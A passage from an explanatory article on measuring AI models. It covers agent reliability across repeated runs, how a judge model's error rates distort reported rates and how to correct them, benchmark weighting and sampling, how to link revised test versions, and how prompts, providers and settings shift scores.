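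OpenAI doesn't give the rate of success in all four attempts, but we can calculate limits for it if the single-attempt rate is the average over the same four attempts. Sol then averaged 4 × 0.559 = 2.24 successes per task, all of them on the 68.7% of tasks it solved at least once. Three successes on each of those tasks would bring the average to only 2.06, so Sol must have solved at least 17% of the tasks all four times. Similar reasoning gives a maximum of 52%. For Astra the limits are 54% and 84%. Astra therefore scores higher than Sol on these tasks under all three rules, although the size of its lead depends heavily on the rule.

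Research on agents in 2026 has paid more attention to repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, and treats the share solved in every run as the measure of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They measured the consistency of outcomes with the formula

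consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and one that succeeds exactly half the time counts as 0. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the measure only makes sense next to a success rate. Its values are also a little high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic system would score 0.2 on average, since five runs can't split evenly.

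Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, including the most recent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, even though they turned off randomness in word choice where the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over 24 months of releases, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved much less than accuracy. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and cover only one harness per benchmark, so the newest agents may do better.

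How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programming assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before anyone uses it. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is not acceptable as an unattended system.

### What a mistaken judge does to a rate

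So far the examples have assumed that somebody can tell a success from a failure without error. Suppose instead that a judge model looks for answers that break a rule. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real violations that it flags. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If a is the true rate of violations, the rate we expect the judge to report is

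observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 flags 60% of answers when 50% are harmful. If 5% of the system's answers in everyday use are harmful, the same judge flags 33%, and most of the answers it flags are harmless.

The formula simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6a. As long as the judge's error rates stay fixed, its scoring therefore doesn't preserve ratios, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't. In this example, violations fell by a factor of ten, but the reported rate fell by less than half.

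A judge can also look unbiased because its errors happen to cancel. At a true rate of 75%, this judge's missed violations and false alarms cancel exactly, so the reported rate is also 75%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which concerns models that recommend products missing from a shop's catalogue, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Together, these 24 errors shifted the reported rate by only 4 percentage points. On data with a different true rate, the judge's errors could shift it by much more.

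Judges that are ordinary programs make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models reviewed all the runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the program had rejected the result. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 22% on two others.

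If 10.7% of a benchmark's recorded failures were really successes and every recorded pass was correct, a reported pass rate of 20% should be nearly 29%. But Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they can't tell how often the programs passed bad work. XLANG Lab, which checked OSWorld 2.0 for both kinds of error, gives an example of how bad work could pass. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

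### Correcting the rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the judge above, (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) recovers the 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen et al., 2026) apply it to judge models. Both estimate the error rates by running the judge on answers that people have already labelled.

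The correction magnifies errors because it divides by TPR − FPR (Youden's J). It also depends heavily on the FPR when violations are rare. An FPR estimate from 200 labelled harmless answers could easily be off by 3 percentage points. If the estimate is 33% instead of 30%, the corrected rate in the example is zero, and if it is 27%, the corrected rate is 9.5%. With fewer labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tried it on film recommendations with only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

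The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. That can fail when the system, the language or the kind of question changes, or when the judge itself changes, for instance because its developer has updated the model. Suppose the judge's FPR falls from 30% to 25% while the evaluated system's true violation rate stays at 50%. The judge now reports 57.5% instead of 60%, and the old correction turns this into 46%, so the system seems safer although only the judge has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that practical guides already recommend testing a new judge on the same human-labelled answers as the old one. This would reveal the change in FPR, provided that the evaluator knows the judge has changed.

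### Comparing two judged systems

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together allow a meaningful comparison of rates. They write about testing AI systems for undesirable behaviour, but think the argument extends to other evaluations. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. So would a comparison of how often one model commits a violation in a single attempt with how often another commits at least one in ten attempts. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each reported rate measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

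A shared judge doesn't guarantee measurement validity. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems have the same true rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. These error rates produce their result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of violations | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
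| Share of answers judged correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate of violations | 46% | 60% |

System A looks safer only because the judge flags fewer of its answers, whether they are harmful or not. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. An earlier study found that a rule-based judge and one based on GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

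Correcting both systems' scores with one set of error rates can widen a false gap between them. If we estimate the judge's error rates on system B and use them for both, B's corrected rate is the true 50%, but A's is (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%. The false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler observed the same effect with real models. He had two judge models mark answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to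 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

A different method, called PPI++, did better. It starts from the accuracy that people found in a labelled sample of the model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (judge's rate on all test answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In biology this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases, since picking whichever method gives the most welcome answer would defeat the purpose. He also wants evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model. A shared correction can be unsafe even when those rates differ only slightly between models. In mathematics, where the two models were practically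 level and the judges' J values did not clearly differ, the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

Replacing the judge can affect some systems more than others. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory procedures, reports scores from two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, for the same answers to 20 tasks. The judges gave exactly the same grade 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. Claude Opus 5 was more lenient, and the average score rose from 0.414 with GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.471 with Claude Opus 5. Scores for GLM 5.2 rose by 0.025, while those for Claude Opus 5's own answers rose by 0.106, the largest increase. Two pairs of closely matched models further down the ranking swapped places.

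Claude Opus 5 may favour its own answers, or it may simply be a lenient judge that gives more credit mainly to good answers. Such leniency would raise the scores of better systems more, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score under both judges. GPT-5.6 Sol also fits this explanation, with the second-highest score and the second-largest increase. Human grades for the same answers could show which judge was more accurate for each system. Agreement between the two judges isn't enough, because both may make the same mistakes.

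## Choosing, weighting and revising the test tasks

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a dialogue test, while model B scores 70 and 75. Even if the judges made no mistakes, which model is better overall depends on how much each test counts. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for 70% of the total, A leads by 78 to 71.5.

### What the weights decide

Let w be coding's share of the total. Then

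A's total = 90w + 50(1 − w)

B's total = 70w + 75(1 − w)

The totals are equal when w is 5/9, or about 56%. Anyone who gives coding more weight than that will prefer A, and anyone who gives it less will prefer B.

The right weighting depends on how the model will be used. If 70% of a company's requests concern code, and a bad answer does about the same harm in either area, 70% is a sensible weight for coding. But if a programmer reviews all the code and nobody reviews the dialogue, a bad answer to a customer might do ten times as much harm. Weighting by harm as well as frequency then gives coding 0.7 × 1 and dialogue 0.3 × 10, so coding's share of the total is 19%, and B leads by 74 to 58.

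A model that outscores another on every test ranks ahead of it under any weighting. For example, if model B scores 60 on coding and 45 on dialogue, and model A scores higher on both, changing the weights cannot put B ahead.

Evaluators often set weights without meaning to. If a test has 400 coding questions and 100 dialogue questions, and its score is the share of correct answers, coding has a weight of 80%. The spread of scores on each task also affects the ranking. Suppose the leading models score between 88 and 92 on coding but between 40 and 80 on dialogue. With equal weights, coding can separate two models' totals by at most 2 points and dialogue by up to 20, so the ranking will depend mostly on dialogue.

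School examiners also have to choose weights when an exam mixes multiple-choice questions with essays. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, a teaching module on test scores, explain that examiners can base the weights on how important each type of question seems, or choose the weights that make the total most reliable. Most versions of item response theory set the weights automatically, giving more to questions that separate people well near a person's own level. The ECI's joint fit weights benchmarks in a similar way, which is reasonable for estimating a shared ability but doesn't account for what any particular user needs.

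### The tasks as a sample

Each test is a sample from a larger set of tasks. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from all the requests a company's staff made last year, and an AI assistant passes 80. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so the pass rate for the whole year's requests probably lies between 72% and 88%.

This calculation works because the evaluator had a list to draw from. Nobody has a list of all coding tasks, and most benchmark designers don't try to approximate one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. To find them, they searched the titles and abstracts of about 46,000 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences for keywords, screened the results with a language model, and had 29 experts read what was left. Of the benchmarks,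 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Tasks chosen because they were easy to get made up all of 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of 27.0%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Taking test tasks from a convenient source can bias the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The score is therefore a poor guide to how a language model will handle the same kind of problem with large numbers. Adding more AIME problems would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

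If we know how a test's mix of tasks differs from the real mix, we can correct for it. Suppose 80% of a test's tasks are writing short functions and 20% are debugging, while a customer's work is the other way round. A model that passes 90% of the function tasks and 40% of the debugging tasks scores 80% on the test, but we would expect it to pass 50% of the customer's tasks. The correction needs separate scores for each kind of task, which many published results don't give. It can't account for kinds of work the test leaves out.

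The review also found that about 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Without an agreed definition, two designers can each draw a careful sample and still sample different things. The reviewers' classifications also involved some judgment. When two of them read the same article, they agreed only moderately.

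### Whether tests with the same label agree

If two tests sample the same ability well, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 to measure safety. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, according to what its creators said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which problems with answer formats had distorted the rankings.

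They calculated a Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, which is 1 if the two rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

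In a second check, Desai and colleagues used the individual answers. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, one that gave each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gave it a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two models predicted them, using the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A larger gain from using separate abilities means that the two benchmarks differ more in what they measure.

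| Pairs of benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

The reasoning benchmarks differ from each other about as much as they differ from the knowledge benchmarks. So a claim that a model is "strong in reasoning but weaker in knowledge" needs support from more than one benchmark of each kind.

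Refusal benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, a pattern that over-refusal tests were designed to show. Anyone who averages the two into a safety score therefore has to choose weights, and those weights can determine which model looks safer.

The way a benchmark scores answers also influenced the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and grouped them by format as multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key, or free answers graded by a model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a model graded them, sharing a label made no measurable contribution to the prediction.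 Perhaps some systems write in a way that judge models score highly, whatever the topic. In a related pattern among the bias benchmarks, a test's gender results agreed better with its own race results than with another test's gender results.

BBQ seems to be mislabelled as a test of social bias. It gives a model a short story, such as one about a man and a woman who go to the gym, followed by a question about which of them is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that relies on stereotypes will pick the man, but a model that reasons badly might too. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

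A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks can mean that one test is faulty, that their designers meant different things by "bias", or that bias has several parts that needn't be correlated. Desai and colleagues say their method can't separate these explanations, so the weak correlation alone doesn't show that the safety benchmarks are bad. But in all three cases, "model A is less biased than model B" may be true on one benchmark and false on another.

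Strong agreement among the capability benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two capability tests will rank them similarly. Likewise, pupils with bigger feet read better across a whole school because they are older. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" which standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Two tests could therefore produce similar rankings of all 53 models but rank the three that a customer is considering in different orders.

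### Whether rankings outlast scores

The best-known evidence that rankings can hold up when the tasks change comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers have used since about 2010 to train and test programs that name the object in a picture. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

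"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets of photographs, chosen by the share of crowdworkers who agreed that a picture showed the named object. When the photographs were chosen to match the original test's level of agreement, the programs' accuracy was on average about 12 percentage points lower than on the original test. It was about 3 points lower with a stricter threshold, and about 2 points higher when only the pictures with the highest agreement were kept. The programs ranked in nearly the same order on all three new test sets.

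Even the 12-point fall partly reflects how the team measured agreement. Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2020 that the agreement scores were noisy because each came from only a few crowdworkers, and that this noise made the new pictures harder than the matching suggested. After they corrected for it, less than 4 points of the fall remained unexplained. An unintended detail of the method had changed the scores without changing the ranking.

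Salaudeen and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt built *ImageNot* (2024), a collection as large as ImageNet but with entirely different categories and much messier pictures. They trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The image programs had all learned from the same training pictures, but each developer of a language model chooses its own training data, and some choose data that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the effects in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They looked at practice on the same kind of question, which breaks no rules, and not at leaked questions. On two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, newer models did better than older ones trained with the same computing power. When the researchers gave every model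 the same practice before testing it, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) then applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without extra training, the models ranked quite differently on different benchmarks, even those testing similar skills. When each model was first fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training examples, the rankings agreed much better.

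This result suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. The rankings after practice show how well a model can learn a task, which matters to a company that plans to train the model further. But a customer who will use the model as it comes should prefer the results without practice, even if they are less consistent. The agreement after practice may also come partly from differences in model size, as it probably does for Desai and colleagues' capability benchmarks.

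Rankings are least reliable between models with close scores. Suppose two models take the same 100 tasks and score 82 and 80. If the first model alone solves seven of the tasks and the second alone solves five, the standard error of the 2-point gap is about 3.5 points, so another sample of tasks could easily reverse the order. Yet only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test to compare results.

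The way an evaluator combines tests can also allow new models to change the order of those already ranked. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tests. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They rank below both A and B on the first two tests, but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

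Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but then the result depends on each test's scale and spread. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt compared such leaderboards to elections and treated each test as a voter. They found that the more the tests' results disagreed, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. A varied collection covers more of what users care about, but this makes its ranking less stable. Publishing the separate scores and letting users apply their own weights avoids some of this instability.

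### Linking two versions of a test

Two pupils who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly in different years haven't necessarily reached the same level, because one year's exam may have been easier. Examiners deal with this by putting some of the same questions, called anchors, in both exams. AI evaluators can use shared tasks in the same way when they revise a benchmark.

Suppose we fit the old and new versions separately, as in item response theory, and each fit sets its own zero. Three anchor tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the new one. The tasks themselves are the same, so the difference must come from the zero. To put the new results on the old scale, we add

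shift = average anchor difficulty on the old scale − average anchor difficulty on the new scale

which is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A model at 2.0 on the new scale is therefore at 1.5 on the old one.

Now suppose the answer to the hardest anchor has leaked onto the internet and into the models' training data. Many models get it right, so the new fit puts its difficulty at 0.0 instead of 1.5.

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale, no leak | New scale, hardest anchor leaked |
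|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Shift | | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The shift is now zero, and every model that takes the new version, including those that never saw the leaked answer, scores half a unit too high on the old scale. The ranking within the new version doesn't reveal the error, because every score is too high by the same amount, but a chart that joins the two versions will show half a unit of progress that didn't happen.

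We can sometimes catch such a leak by looking at the anchors one at a time. Two of them give a shift of −0.5 and the leaked one gives +1.0, so taking the median instead of the average would recover −0.5. Using more anchors also helps. With 30, one leak of this size would change the average shift only from −0.5 to −0.45. Tong and Kolen mention comparing separate fits as a standard way to find questions that behave differently in two groups.

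However, an anchor can behave oddly without having leaked. It may involve long calculations that the new models have learned to do well, in which case dropping it would remove real progress from the comparison. If all the anchors leaked to the same extent, each would give the same wrong shift, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error. An evaluator would need newly written tasks of the same kind to find it.

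Linking tests is harder when schools want to follow pupils as they grow up, because eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds need different tests. Vertical scaling puts the tests for successive grades on one scale. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulates grades 3 to 6, with each grade taking 20 questions and sharing 10 with each neighbouring grade. The shared questions place grade 4 at 0.82 on the grade 3 scale, grade 5 at 0.57 above grade 4, and grade 6 at 0.40 above grade 5. Adding these shifts puts grade 6 at 1.78 on the grade 3 scale, compared with a true value of 1.8.

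The simulated pupils all answered according to the statistical model that the program assumed, so this is the best case. Briggs warns that errors in the links can add up as a chain gets longer. Fitting all the grades together, as the ECI does with its benchmarks, would avoid the chain, but it requires the stronger assumption that a single ability accounts for performance in every grade. According to Tong and Kolen, separate fits were more accurate in several comparisons where the assumed model was wrong.

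The resulting scales also depend on how people define growth. Examiners can measure progress in the whole subject or only in the material of two neighbouring grades, and they can choose shared questions that the older pupils mastered long ago or ones that the younger pupils have just begun to learn. For one well-known American test, the developers decided in advance that average yearly growth should shrink in the higher grades, and assigned the scores accordingly. Scales made with other methods often show growth slowing down too, but Briggs says that we can't tell whether the slowdown is real without settling whether equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of learning. The dispute over AI's apparent acceleration in 2024 is also about whether equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of progress.

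Evaluators can run the same AI model on the old and new versions of a test, as long as its developer still makes it available. A pupil who takes both papers will remember some of the first, but running a model on the old version doesn't affect its results on the new one. If an evaluator runs ten models on both versions, their paired scores show directly how the revision changed the results. Shared tasks matter most for models that are no longer available, because those models can't be run on the new version.

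### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, divided into Tiers 1 to 3 and a more difficult Tier 4. In a notice of 11 May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number grew after a human review. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

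Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the models rank similarly on the new version and that their scores are "higher across the board". A simple calculation shows why we might expect this. Suppose 43% of the problems have a wrong answer in the key, so no model can get them right, and the other 57% are equally hard. A model that solves 90% of sound problems will score 51%, and one that solves 80% will score 46%. The errors multiply every score by 0.57, which preserves the order and ratios of the scores but shrinks a 10-point gap to less than 6 points.

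Epoch AI applies this reasoning to keep the old results in the ECI. It uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4 to rescale the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. An old score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 therefore counts as 40/57, or 70%. If a model has taken both versions, only its new score enters the fit. The rescaling is sensible, but it relies on the assumptions that models got no credit on faulty problems and that those problems would have been about as hard as the rest. Epoch AI could test these assumptions with the models that took both versions.

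Some of the errors had penalised models for answering correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one public problem contained a mistake, and that several models had correctly answered the question as written. Epoch AI had also made smaller corrections to the old version without replacing it. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could regrade the existing answers to one, but had to rerun models on the other, and did so only for those that had scored above 10%. Each problem counts for about 2 percentage points on the private set of 48. So even two "version 1" scores may not be comparable unless one knows when Epoch AI last updated them.

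Correcting an answer key does not change who has seen the problems or which problems each evaluator uses. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch's partly because OpenAI used a different set, with 180 problems instead of 290.

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. A chart that joined these scores to the old ones without rescaling would seem to show a sudden leap in mathematical ability, though much of the increase would come from changes to the answer key.

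### When a test is past repair

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real faults in published software, and a fix succeeds if the program then passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped treating it as a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

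OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so we can't apply the 59.4% to all 500. But about 82 of the 138 it picked were faulty, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark had this defect. If the checks on those problems rejected every correct solution that didn't happen to match what they expected, a perfect programmer who had never seen the problems might score no more than about 84%. A model that had memorised the published fixes could score higher, so a higher score near the top of the range could reflect memorisation instead of better programming.

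This is why OpenAI decided to abandon the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath. People can rewrite faulty checks, but doing so can't undo a model's exposure to published answers. Leaked tasks are also poor anchors, so a successor that kept some of them to link the two versions could have the same error as in the example above.

Old results may still be worth keeping. Epoch AI lists SWE-bench Verified among the 59 benchmarks for the ECI, although it rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. Scores from models released before the test problems were widely used can help place those models on the scale. The risk is that newer models have memorized the problems, which would make the benchmark look easier than it was and lower the older models' estimated abilities.

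### An index that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 under an earlier version of the index and 53 under version 4.3, released in September 2026, although the model hadn't become less capable.

Suppose a company's index is the plain average of ten tests, and a model's average is 61. The company replaces two tests on which the model scored 80 and 70 with harder ones on which it scores 40 and 30. The model's total falls by 80 points and its average by 8, to 53, even though its results on the other eight tests have not changed.

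For version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors in answer keys, stopped counting slow but correct programs as failures in one test, and set a new fixed point for the Elo ratings that go into the index. It also kept more of the data private to make it harder for developers to prepare for the tests. According to its list of changes, version 4.3 then replaced a test of banking tasks with one of business automation and moved to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench. The single number on the leaderboard therefore combines the effects of correcting errors, as in the answer keys, with those of changing what the index measures, as in the switch from banking to business automation.

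Comparing leaders' scores across versions can be badly misleading. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led with 51 when version 4.0 came out. That version had dropped three older tests of general knowledge, contest mathematics and contest programming. Comparing that 51 with the 53 that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared on version 4.3 could make it seem that AI had barely improved. Measuring the improvement would require GPT-5.2's score on version 4.3, or results on the tests that both versions share.

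We also can't convert between versions by adding the same number of points to every model's score. GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 but is 6 points ahead on version 4.3, with 53 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 47, because GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 2 points more in the change. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra only on version 4.2, and the two are level at the top on version 4.3.

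## Software, tools and settings around the model

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks, agree on how to judge every answer and still report different scores. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, determine only how it responds to a given input. The score also depends on the exact input, the tools available to the model and which part of its output counts as the answer.

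Suppose an agent has to repair a program that prints the wrong dates on invoices. The weights and the task stay the same throughout this table.

| Step | What someone has to choose | How the score could change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The wording around the task | The agent explains the fault but repairs nothing, because the prompt didn't ask for a repair |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of words | The agent finds the fault on one run and misses it on the next |
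| Tools | A command line alone, or search and editing tools too | The agent overlooks a second file with the same fault |
| Execution environment | Memory, time limits, installed software | The program runs out of memory before the agent can check its repair |
| Provider | The company whose computers run the model | The reply stops halfway at a length limit |
| Answer extraction | The rule for finding the answer in the output | The agent pastes the repair into its reply, but the scoring program checks only the files |

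When a score shifts after someone changes the software, tools or settings around a model, the cause may be noise, a fault or a real effect. Noise also appears when the evaluator reruns the old set-up unchanged. A fault is an unintended part of the test, such as a length limit lower than the provider advertises. A real effect persists across reruns and comes from a convention, such as whether to give the agent a search tool.

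### Prompts, sampling and answer extraction

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so it needs no tools and hardly any environment. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI compared how four software libraries present these questions to a model.

| Library | Instruction about the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | 0 |
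| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the one it rates most likely. At 0, it always picks the most likely word.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 of the 198 questions. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same, and the differences between settings were not statistically significant. The prompt may still have a small effect, since 198 questions are too few to distinguish an effect of a few points from noise.

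Developers' own scores on this test also tend to match independent results. Epoch AI compared eight scores that developers had reported or endorsed with the results of its own runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant, though the comparison could only have detected gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more. In an earlier case, Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

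Answer extraction can push a score below that of random guessing. Three older models, including Yi-34B-Chat, scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's runs, although random guessing gives 25%. They often failed to write "Answer:" and a letter, and the scoring program gave no credit for those questions. Whether that rule is too strict depends on who will use the answers, because a chemist can find the answer in an untidy paragraph but a program that expects one letter may not. The harness in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* is more lenient and prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid.

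### Providers and programming interfaces

Developers of open models publish the weights, and many companies then run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. Much of the variation came from faults. Some providers rejected requests for arriving too fast, returned empty or unfinished replies, or had lower length limits than they advertised. When requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to providers, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right setting for reasoning effort (how long a model works on a problem before answering), so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

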